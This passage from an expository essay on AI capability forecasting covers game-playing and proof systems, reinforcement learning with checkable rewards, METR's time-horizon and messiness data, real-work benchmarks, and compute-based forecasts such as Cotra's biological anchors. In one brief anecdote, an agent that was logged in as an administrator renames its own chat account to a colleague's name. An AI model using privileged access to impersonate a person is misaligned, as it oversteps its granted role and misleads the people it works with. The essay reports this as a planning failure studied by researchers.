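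The closest copy of a game program is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024 and described in *Nature* in 2025. It treats a mathematical proof as a game for one player:

1. A neural network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how much work remains.
2. A search explores the promising steps, as AlphaZero's search explores moves.
3. Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, determines whether the proof is correct.
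4. The network learns from the proofs that succeed, then tries harder statements.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard, although some problems took it days.

Self-play has also reappeared. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 project led from Tsinghua University, one language model both sets programming puzzles and solves them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for setting puzzles that it always or never solves, so the difficulty rises with its ability.

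These results support the step-by-step picture less than they seem to. A formal proof keeps most of the assumptions of Go: everything is visible, the rules are exact, nobody interferes, and a computer scores the result. By Russell's own distinction, this is mostly a harder problem of the same type. Advertising and grasping are better evidence, because rival bidders conceal what they are willing to pay and an unfamiliar object may slip.

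Games also deserve only part of the credit, because researchers often used them to improve and test methods that came from other fields. Russell traces the study of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty to economics and operations research. AlphaStar used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had designed for translation.

### Language models took a different route

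The transformer is also the basis of modern language models, which became broad by learning to predict text rather than by dropping Go's assumptions one at a time. During training, the model receives part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the word or fragment that actually came next.

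Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord that the heating has "still" not been repaired. A model can predict the rest of the letter more easily if it can infer that the tenant has complained before, how people behave when they are cold, and what this tenant wants. Hidden information, unstated rules and other minds are therefore in the training data from the start. The data also includes the common sense that Minsky and Papert meant to write down, which they guessed would take less than a million statements. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and word fragments in 2020.

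GPT-3 could attempt translation, poetry, computer code and advice, but it did many things badly. It got only about 9% of five-digit additions right in OpenAI's tests. Although it had no body, it resembled one of Brooks's robots more than AlphaGo, because it met a wide range of situations with little skill and improved from there.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also have a mixed record. They were right that joining microworlds together would not produce common sense. They suspected that common sense was a skill learned from many special cases, with no theory behind it, and language models fit that description well. But they also thought that a neural network might need human desires, emotions and a humanlike body before it could generalise as people do, whereas language models generalise across most everyday subjects without them.

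Predicting text has simplifications of its own. The model is scored automatically after every word, and there is plenty of text to train on. Its predictions don't change the document, so a bad one doesn't affect what the model sees next in training. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that language models faced the whole problem at once, because predicting text removed assumptions about what a task contains but kept most of the simplifications that make practice easy.

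### Does this refute the step-by-step picture?

AI systems did not become broad in the way Russell described, with the field removing one simplifying assumption at a time. Nobody taught a chess program to handle hidden cards, then unknown rules, and finally conversation. This history refutes one version of the claim that success in a simplified world counts as progress toward general AI.

The claim about order is easier to defend if the forecaster specifies a level of performance. Programs became superhuman at chess, then Go, then poker, while language models were still weak at most of the tasks they were tried on. GPT-3's poor arithmetic is not a counterexample, because calculators could add accurately long before GPT-3 existed.

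ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with this forecasting method. Its puzzles keep more of the original four simplifying assumptions than conversation does, so AI should have mastered them first. Yet in March 2026 the leading language models still failed almost completely at them, years after language models learned to hold a sensible conversation.

The longer list explains the reversal because it includes practice. The models could learn from an enormous number of conversations in human writing, but nobody could practise on the private puzzles. A forecaster who leaves practice off the list will predict the wrong order.

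### Where the two routes met

Early language models could attempt a much wider range of tasks than superhuman game programs could, but they performed poorly. Researchers combined the two approaches by training language models further with reinforcement learning, on tasks where a computer could check the answer. The first well-known result was OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024. *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay written soon afterwards, points out that o1's long chains of reasoning required a new way of training, not just greater scale.

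OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method when it released its R1 models in January 2025. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training method compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

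If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. This method is a simplified variant of PPO.

If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network that began by typing random characters would almost never get a right answer to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16, while for a model that succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. Broad training on text made the game methods usable here because it raised the success rate enough for the model to earn rewards.

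DeepSeek's R1-Zero model had no worked examples of reasoning to copy at this stage. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used some written examples and further training to produce the main R1 model.

The combined approach soon overtook the specialist one. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into Lean before AlphaProof could work on them.

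Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that it made models much more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the original models caught up or did better when both had hundreds of tries. This suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more dependable. But researchers at Nvidia reported later that year that longer training did produce solutions the original model never found. Even greater dependability alone would matter a great deal in long jobs, where errors accumulate.

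Checkable problems bring back some of the simplifications of a game, including automatic scores and restarts without penalty, so the important question is again whether the gains last without them. The model that Shen and colleagues trained on interactive problems also improved on kinds of problems it had not practised, but those were scored automatically too.

*AI is Racing Forward* lists some tasks without such scores, including managing a room of eight-year-olds, writing a tightly plotted novel and finding out why a team is performing badly. The list dates from 2024 and is weak evidence of what current systems can do, but another point in the essay still holds. Tasks that need little context and have clear answers are the easiest to test an AI system on, and also the easiest to train it on. Rapid gains on such tasks are therefore a poor guide to how well AI can do jobs that leave few written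 records and take months to judge.

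## How do today's AI agents fare as tasks lose their simplifications?

Much of the systematic evidence on how language-model agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that agents can finish, and has also recorded which of its tasks have features that make them messier than a clean test problem. Its data are the closest available to a direct test of how agents perform when simplifying assumptions are removed.

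### Task length in human working time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks to leading models released between 2019 and 2025. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. For most of the tasks, METR timed skilled professionals and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours would count as two hours long.

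METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, since p is one half when t/h is 1.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With these values, the curve gives o3 an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, a 22% chance on an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance on a task of about half a minute. METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure success rates as high as 99%, so the last figure only illustrates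 how quickly the horizon shrinks when a job has to go right almost every time.

AI agents' success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a simple account of accumulating errors would suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If so, o3's success rate would halve with every further 110 minutes, and it would complete only about 5% of eight-hour tasks. One likely reason its success rate falls more slowly is that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A forecaster therefore can't reliably predict from a task's length alone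 whether a particular agent will complete it.

The time horizon also differs from the planning horizon because it measures human working time. A task can take people a long time because it has many steps, because one step is hard, or because they have to look things up. METR tries to exclude jobs that are long only through repetition. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but counts debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault, as one long task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps, which is a reason to think length itself matters.

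### From two hours to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Between then and 2025, the longest horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, increasing the total to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimates of the growth rate depend on both the tasks and the period:

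| Tasks | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original tasks, later models added | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Revised tasks | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Revised tasks | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The revised tasks also soon became too easy for the models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the suite had few very long tasks and that the model could do most of the tasks in it. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

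METR published a longer suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate, about tenfold a year, is much faster than the original trend, although January's estimate for models since 2024 was faster still.

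The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This is consistent with models improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check their answers during training.

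*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers similar evidence. It found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have improved at the same rate.

### Whose hours?

A time horizon depends on who METR times. The people in the original study were experts but new to each project. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues gave real repair jobs from one of METR's own software projects to both its maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, a maintainer added simple comments to ten files in five minutes, while a contractor took 93 minutes.

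The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. But the contractors often didn't know the tools, whereas the models could use the tools but had trouble navigating the larger project. Everyone else lacks the hidden information that maintainers remember, so METR's horizons describe a capable new hire more closely than an established employee. Measured against maintainers, the same models would have horizons 5 to 18 times shorter. That is a lag of 1.3 to 2.4 years at the original growth rate, or 8 to 15 months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

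The human completion times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with this uncertainty included. If all the times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of people who finished understate the difficulty of tasks that many others failed.

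The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version. That makes sense, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would change the growth rate. If more skilled people tended to attempt the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizons of the newest models would have grown faster than the chart shows.

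Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. No measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as large an improvement as going from one week to two. So although AI is "improving exponentially" when measured by how long tasks take humans, its capability may not be. Kwa and colleagues give an extreme case. A system that could do everything experts can, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon, so the time-horizon curve would have to shoot upwards before such a system arrived, even if the underlying improvement were smooth. The objection matters less for forecasting when agents will complete month-long software tasks, because that forecast needs only a threshold.

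### The messiness factors as a list of assumptions

METR's tasks keep many of the simplifications on the combined list. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that code scores every task, no task involves working with or against other autonomous agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. To see how much this matters, they recorded which of 16 messiness factors were present in each task of about a minute or longer. Fourteen of these factors correspond fairly well to simplifying assumptions, though the matching below is a reconstruction.

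| Assumption | Messiness factors that mark its absence |
|---|---|
| Everything relevant is visible | The agent has to seek out information |
| The rules are known | It is hard to tell which effects the agent caused |
| There are no other agents | An opponent exploits weaknesses; the task needs real-time coordination |
| The world waits | The environment changes by itself |
| The objective is known | Part of the scoring is undisclosed; the result has to serve an unstated purpose |
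| Resets are free | The agent can't easily start again; early mistakes may be permanent; a vital resource can run out |
| Scoring is automatic | A person has to judge some results; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| Practice is unlimited | The situation is novel |
| The designers have settled what matters | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it |

The other two factors are whether the agent has to modify itself or its tools, and whether it has to make itself generally more capable. These add unusual demands rather than remove simplifications. METR has no factor for random outcomes or for whether the agent gets a ready-made interface, and an agent can do nearly all the tasks by typing commands, so the scale would barely reflect a robot's main difficulties.

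Some of the matches are loose. METR defines a "novel" task as one with an unusual constraint, so a model may still have practised on thousands of tasks like it. The information factor records whether the agent has to look for something, but not how well that thing is hidden.

METR added up the factors to give each task a messiness score. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. According to Kwa and colleagues, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any of their tasks.

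### A fixed handicap or slower progress?

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. That figure can only be an approximation within the range METR tested. A research paper with a messiness score of 12 is nearly nine points messier than the average task, which would lower an agent's success rate by about 70 percentage points. An agent that completed half of the tasks of average messiness would then have a success rate below zero.

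More surprisingly, messiness did not seem to slow progress. Kwa and colleagues split tasks of under an hour into a messier and a cleaner half, and success rates in both rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

For a forecaster, whether progress is slower on messy work matters more than how much shorter the time horizon is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one month of work, or 167 hours, would take about eight doublings, which at 218 days each comes to 4.8 years. If the horizon on messy work were half as long, that would add one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas progress at half the speed would add another 4.8 years.

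The results up to 2025 favour the fixed handicap and fit poorly with the idea that AI removes one assumption at a time. Agents seem to have improved on clean and messy tasks together. But METR's score can't be used to decide between the two views, because it adds different factors as if they were interchangeable. A task with hidden information and no resets gets the same score as one with an opponent and a changing environment. Agents could have improved quickly on the first kind and slowly on the second, and the total would not show the difference. The suite also had few tasks that involved other agents at all, and only five of those required code that could withstand an adversary.

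Length complicates the comparison further, because the messier tasks tended to be longer and very few short tasks were very messy. Adjusting statistically for length helps, but the data contain little direct evidence about short, messy jobs, such as settling an argument between two customers. METR also picked factors that it expected to trouble the models of the time, so the handicap probably looks larger than it would with a neutral list. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues expect adjustments based on these factors to work less well for much later models.

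### Scrambled file names

A cleaner way to measure one kind of mess is to change it while keeping the task the same. Kwa and colleagues tried this with a task in which the agent searches a set of folders for a fact, such as how many tasks the best agent completed according to "the AR report". They replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files names like "final". They also removed the mention of the report from the instructions, telling the agent only that one of the files contained the answer.

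People took 53 minutes on the modified task, compared with 24 on the original. Based on the fitted curve, o1's success rate should have dropped from about 60% to 43%, but it rose from 34% to 50%. The name in the original instructions had misled o1, which often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. When the instructions didn't include the name, o1 searched more widely.

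This is weak evidence for any general rule. METR made about a hundred runs, and if it divided them evenly, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The instructions changed along with the file names, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in any list of assumptions based on what people imagine would make a job harder for them. An agent can read every file in a folder quickly, so uninformative names may barely hinder it, but a slightly wrong name that wouldn't fool a person can make its search fail.

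### Work that people have to judge

Automatic scoring is among the hardest simplifications to give up, because without it an expert has to review every result. When METR did this, agents' measured performance fell substantially. In the follow-up study, published in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the code METR reviewed was ready to use. Even the work that passed typically lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or was badly organised. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix such work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole job.

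The model is old, and current agents write much better code. But the gap it revealed is harder to dismiss, because tests check only the requirements someone thought to write down.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including architectural drawings, animations and games. People then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

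The rise is dramatic, and it came on work that nobody had designed as a test, but the score is still much lower than the time horizon would suggest. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and its success rate falls with task length along a curve shaped like o3's, it should complete about three quarters of projects that long. Its actual score corresponds to a horizon of roughly two and a half hours. Part of the difference must come from the kind of work. METR found in 2025 that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, and many freelance projects depend on how something looks or sounds.

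These projects are simplified too. Each comes with a written brief and the necessary files, whereas a freelancer often spends the first day finding out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to the client.

Epoch tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the agent has to gather the context itself. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had earlier tried to give AI a set of work tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the scoring criteria. As with the household robots scored by stages, this doesn't mean that they finished 65% of the jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including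 the two newest, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers handed to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% unaided in October 2026, twice the share in March. A time horizon of 40 hours would imply a success rate of about 90%. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents completing 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring supplies a steady stream of readings, while new serving code has to fit into a large existing system, which may be the difficulty METR's maintainers exposed.

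The trend is difficult to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they hand over only jobs they expect to succeed, 46% overstates the agents' ability. The agents may also have improved by more than the doubling suggests, if researchers have been delegating harder tasks since March.

### How long runs go wrong

Time horizons measure whether agents fail but don't show how they fail. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, it had repeated an action that didn't work. o1 did this in 2 of its 32 failures, but in half of the 32 it gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it.

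Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that mattered, which typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information before the failure that contradicted the error. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failed runs.

In one run in a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply.

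These failures suggest that coping with partial observability requires an agent to revise its beliefs, as the listener in the tiger problem does, as well as see the relevant information. A free reset to the state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again.

The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from an early mistake. Its runs came from older multi-agent systems, and Wang and colleagues used Claude to classify the failures. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, a content filter stopped the controlling model and the harness produced a final answer by itself. Counting these as planning failures would mistake a fault in the surrounding software for one in the model.

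### Scales for what a task demands

Messiness scores treat every factor as equally important and either present or absent. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead rate each task on 18 scales, most of which run from 0 to 5 or higher, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and several kinds of knowledge. Others rate how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person, so something like METR's measure is one of the 18 scales.

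The method works in stages:

1. A language model rates every question on every scale, following written descriptions of the levels. Zhou and colleagues did this for about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.
2. The AI system under study answers the questions.
3. For each scale, a curve relates the system's success to the level of demand. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, just as with a time horizon.
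4. A statistical model learns from the ratings and results to predict whether the system will answer a new question correctly.

The predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and another large model of its generation. The ratings also showed that a benchmark based on civil service examinations, meant to test logical reasoning, also depends heavily on specialised knowledge.

The ranking rule for sets of assumptions has no weights, so it leaves many pairs of tasks unranked. ADeLe estimates weights from results, so it can make a prediction for any pair. But those weights are specific to one system, and a forecaster wants to know about systems that don't exist yet. One could track how each ability has risen from one model to the next and extend the trends, but an ability that has improved steadily for two years may stop improving.

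Nearly all the questions in the study were also ones that a model answers in one go. A scale for modelling other minds can rate a question about what a character in a story believes, but it doesn't measure how an agent copes when a real person changes their mind halfway through a job. The 18 scales also don't cover permanent mistakes or a world that changes while the agent works. METR's factors include both, but only as yes-or-no marks on tasks that seldom have them. Forecasters can say that agents do worse on messy work, but they can't say which kind of mess is holding agents back until somebody rates long, messy jobs by degree on each of these features and runs successive models on them.

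## How does the approach compare with forecasting from compute trends?

The best-known quantitative forecasts of general AI come from estimating how much computing power a humanlike mind would need, then extrapolating hardware trends to work out when somebody could afford it. They include little about tasks. Modern versions track training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

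### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, who gave his name to the paradox about easy and hard skills, also made one of the most careful early forecasts of this kind. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, which he took to detect about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

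1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take about 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching all of it would take 100 trillion. He expected computers that powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

Moravec was nearly right about the hardware. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, although these are not quite the same as the instructions he counted. But there were still no robots with human skills.

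Moravec thought a shortage of computing power also explained AI's slow start. He wrote that the typical AI program between 1960 and 1990 had only about a million instructions per second to work with, because the field spread cheaper machines among more researchers. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed, believing that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. The same disagreement applies to each simplifying assumption, since removing it might take more compute, a new idea or both.

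In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computers mattered for AI progress. Hanson pointed out that if progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. AI companies have since concentrated computing power in a few places, and progress did speed up, but they also hired many more researchers.

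In his essay, Moravec forecast which abilities computers would gain first. He imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers gradually flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This order has held up fairly well, but he based it on his knowledge of AI research, and it can't be derived from the retina calculation. A compute forecaster who wants to predict particular abilities needs a separate account of what makes tasks hard.

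### Scaling laws

Moravec assumed that better hardware would lead to better programs. Scaling laws measure how much better. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as training compute C grows. If the model and its training data grow together, the loss is roughly proportional to

C^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times reduces it by about 29%. This lets a company estimate a large model's loss from much smaller training runs.

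The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Nobody could have predicted from the loss curve that GPT-3 would write passable poetry but do badly at arithmetic.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra combined the brain comparison with scaling laws in a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report aimed to forecast "transformative" AI, which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. In an interview with Filan (2021), she said that earlier brain-based forecasts had underestimated how hard it is to find a program that behaves like a brain, even with a computer powerful enough to run it.

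She assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly one per synapse. She also assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times larger, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The table gives her six estimates of the compute needed to train such a model, as summarised by Epoch AI. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

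| Basis of the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
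| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Cotra combined the estimates with projections of chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. The result was an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2030 and a 50% chance by 2052.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute. Cotra expected this gain to be about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had researched this part of the model least. The actual gain was about threefold a year, so effective compute, which counts both additional hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the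 expected 3.6-fold.

Cotra's most heavily weighted estimate of the compute the brain-sized network needs, 3 × 10³⁴ operations, is about 10¹¹ times what GPT-3 used in 2020. Closing that gap would take about 20 years if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but only 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, even a thousandfold error in the estimate would move the date by only three years.

### Long tasks inside a compute forecast

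Three of Cotra's six estimates differ from one another only in what she calls the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This length is not the same as METR's time horizon, which measures human working time, or the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues, which measures how far an agent has to search.

Her calculation for these three estimates is roughly

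training compute = F × H × N,

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of examples the model needs. A "second" here means as much experience as a person takes in during one second. A language model finds out how well it did after every word, while a StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes to learn whether it won. If feedback takes an hour instead of a second, training needs 3,600 times as much compute.

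This compute forecast therefore already includes the short-horizon assumption and estimates how much compute it would take to relax it. According to Epoch AI, Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. She told Filan that the settings researchers used for Atari games in 2015 had programs optimize over the next seven seconds, while those for Dota 2 and StarCraft in 2020 covered five to ten minutes. She expected horizons to keep lengthening as researchers moved to more realistic tasks.

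Cotra distinguished long horizons from unreliable feedback. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its answers needs more images, but it can process them all at once. A robot making coffee has to walk to the kitchen, fill the pot and wait for it to boil before it gets feedback on the coffee. Rewarding each correct step shortens the wait, just as a combination lock is easier to open if it shows which presses are correct.

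So far, training models to do long tasks has taken less compute than estimates based on H. Language models learn mostly from text, with feedback after every word, yet recent ones can finish software jobs that take a person a week. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Even adjusted for five years of better algorithms, that is hundreds of times less than Cotra's estimate for the shortest feedback times. Models seem to learn most of what a long task requires from quick feedback, and then need much less practice on whole tasks.

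This shows that a forecaster shouldn't use the length of a job as the value of H. It doesn't refute her estimates, because current models are not transformative in her sense. Astral Codex Ten comes close to equating job length with H when it treats METR's results as evidence that feedback within seconds is not enough for general AI. Those results don't measure how often a model received feedback while learning to do the tasks.

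Past growth rates can also be used to estimate how much more compute longer tasks need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that OpenAI's total research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so compute about doubled each time task length doubled. More recently, time horizons have grown about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At those rates, spending rises only about 40% each time task length doubles. Neither comparison proves that compute caused the improvement, since algorithms and training methods were improving too.

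### "Another three orders of magnitude"

Russell was sceptical that more compute would be enough. He told the Future of Life Institute in June 2020 that an agent with unlimited computing power could treat the whole universe as one unknown, partially observable decision process. It would solve that process, take one action, then solve it again about every millisecond. Real minds can't do this, so people switch fluidly between many kinds of thinking. Russell said "I just smile" when people talked of surpassing human intelligence by scaling up deep learning by "another three orders of magnitude", because AI researchers were so far from understanding how to make machines switch in the same way.

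The thousandfold increase Russell mentioned has since happened. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. At that rate, the thousandfold increase took a little over four years and was complete by about autumn 2024.

The best models then, such as o1, were not more intelligent than people in general, so Russell was right to doubt the claim. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games and play them at least as efficiently as a typical successful person. However, none of the models Hong tested in November met Epoch's standard for an employee.

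Some of Russell's other remarks in the same conversation look less accurate. He said that deep learning systems could not usefully acquire knowledge by reading a book, and that the field would stall unless it brought back other ideas from AI. But he also said that deep learning could progress for another decade without major conceptual advances.

The argument is hard to settle because nobody tested the effect of compute alone. Algorithms improved about threefold a year while training compute grew fivefold, and developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Russell could reasonably count reinforcement learning among the older ideas he wanted the field to bring back.

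Compute may not keep growing this fast either. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if developers use a larger share of the chips or train for longer. But longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

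### How many years does an assumption cost?

The two approaches can be linked by a simple formula, which is this text's own reconstruction. Suppose developers can now afford the compute C for a task that keeps a certain assumption, and that the same task without the assumption needs m times as much. If the compute they can afford grows g-fold a year, it will reach C × gᵗ after t years. The harder task becomes affordable when gᵗ = m, so the delay in years is

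t = ln m / ln g.

If m is 1,000 and g is 4, the delay is 6.91 / 1.39, or about 5 years. The table gives the delay for other values. The multipliers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a general multiplier for any of the four main assumptions.

| Extra compute needed (m) | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
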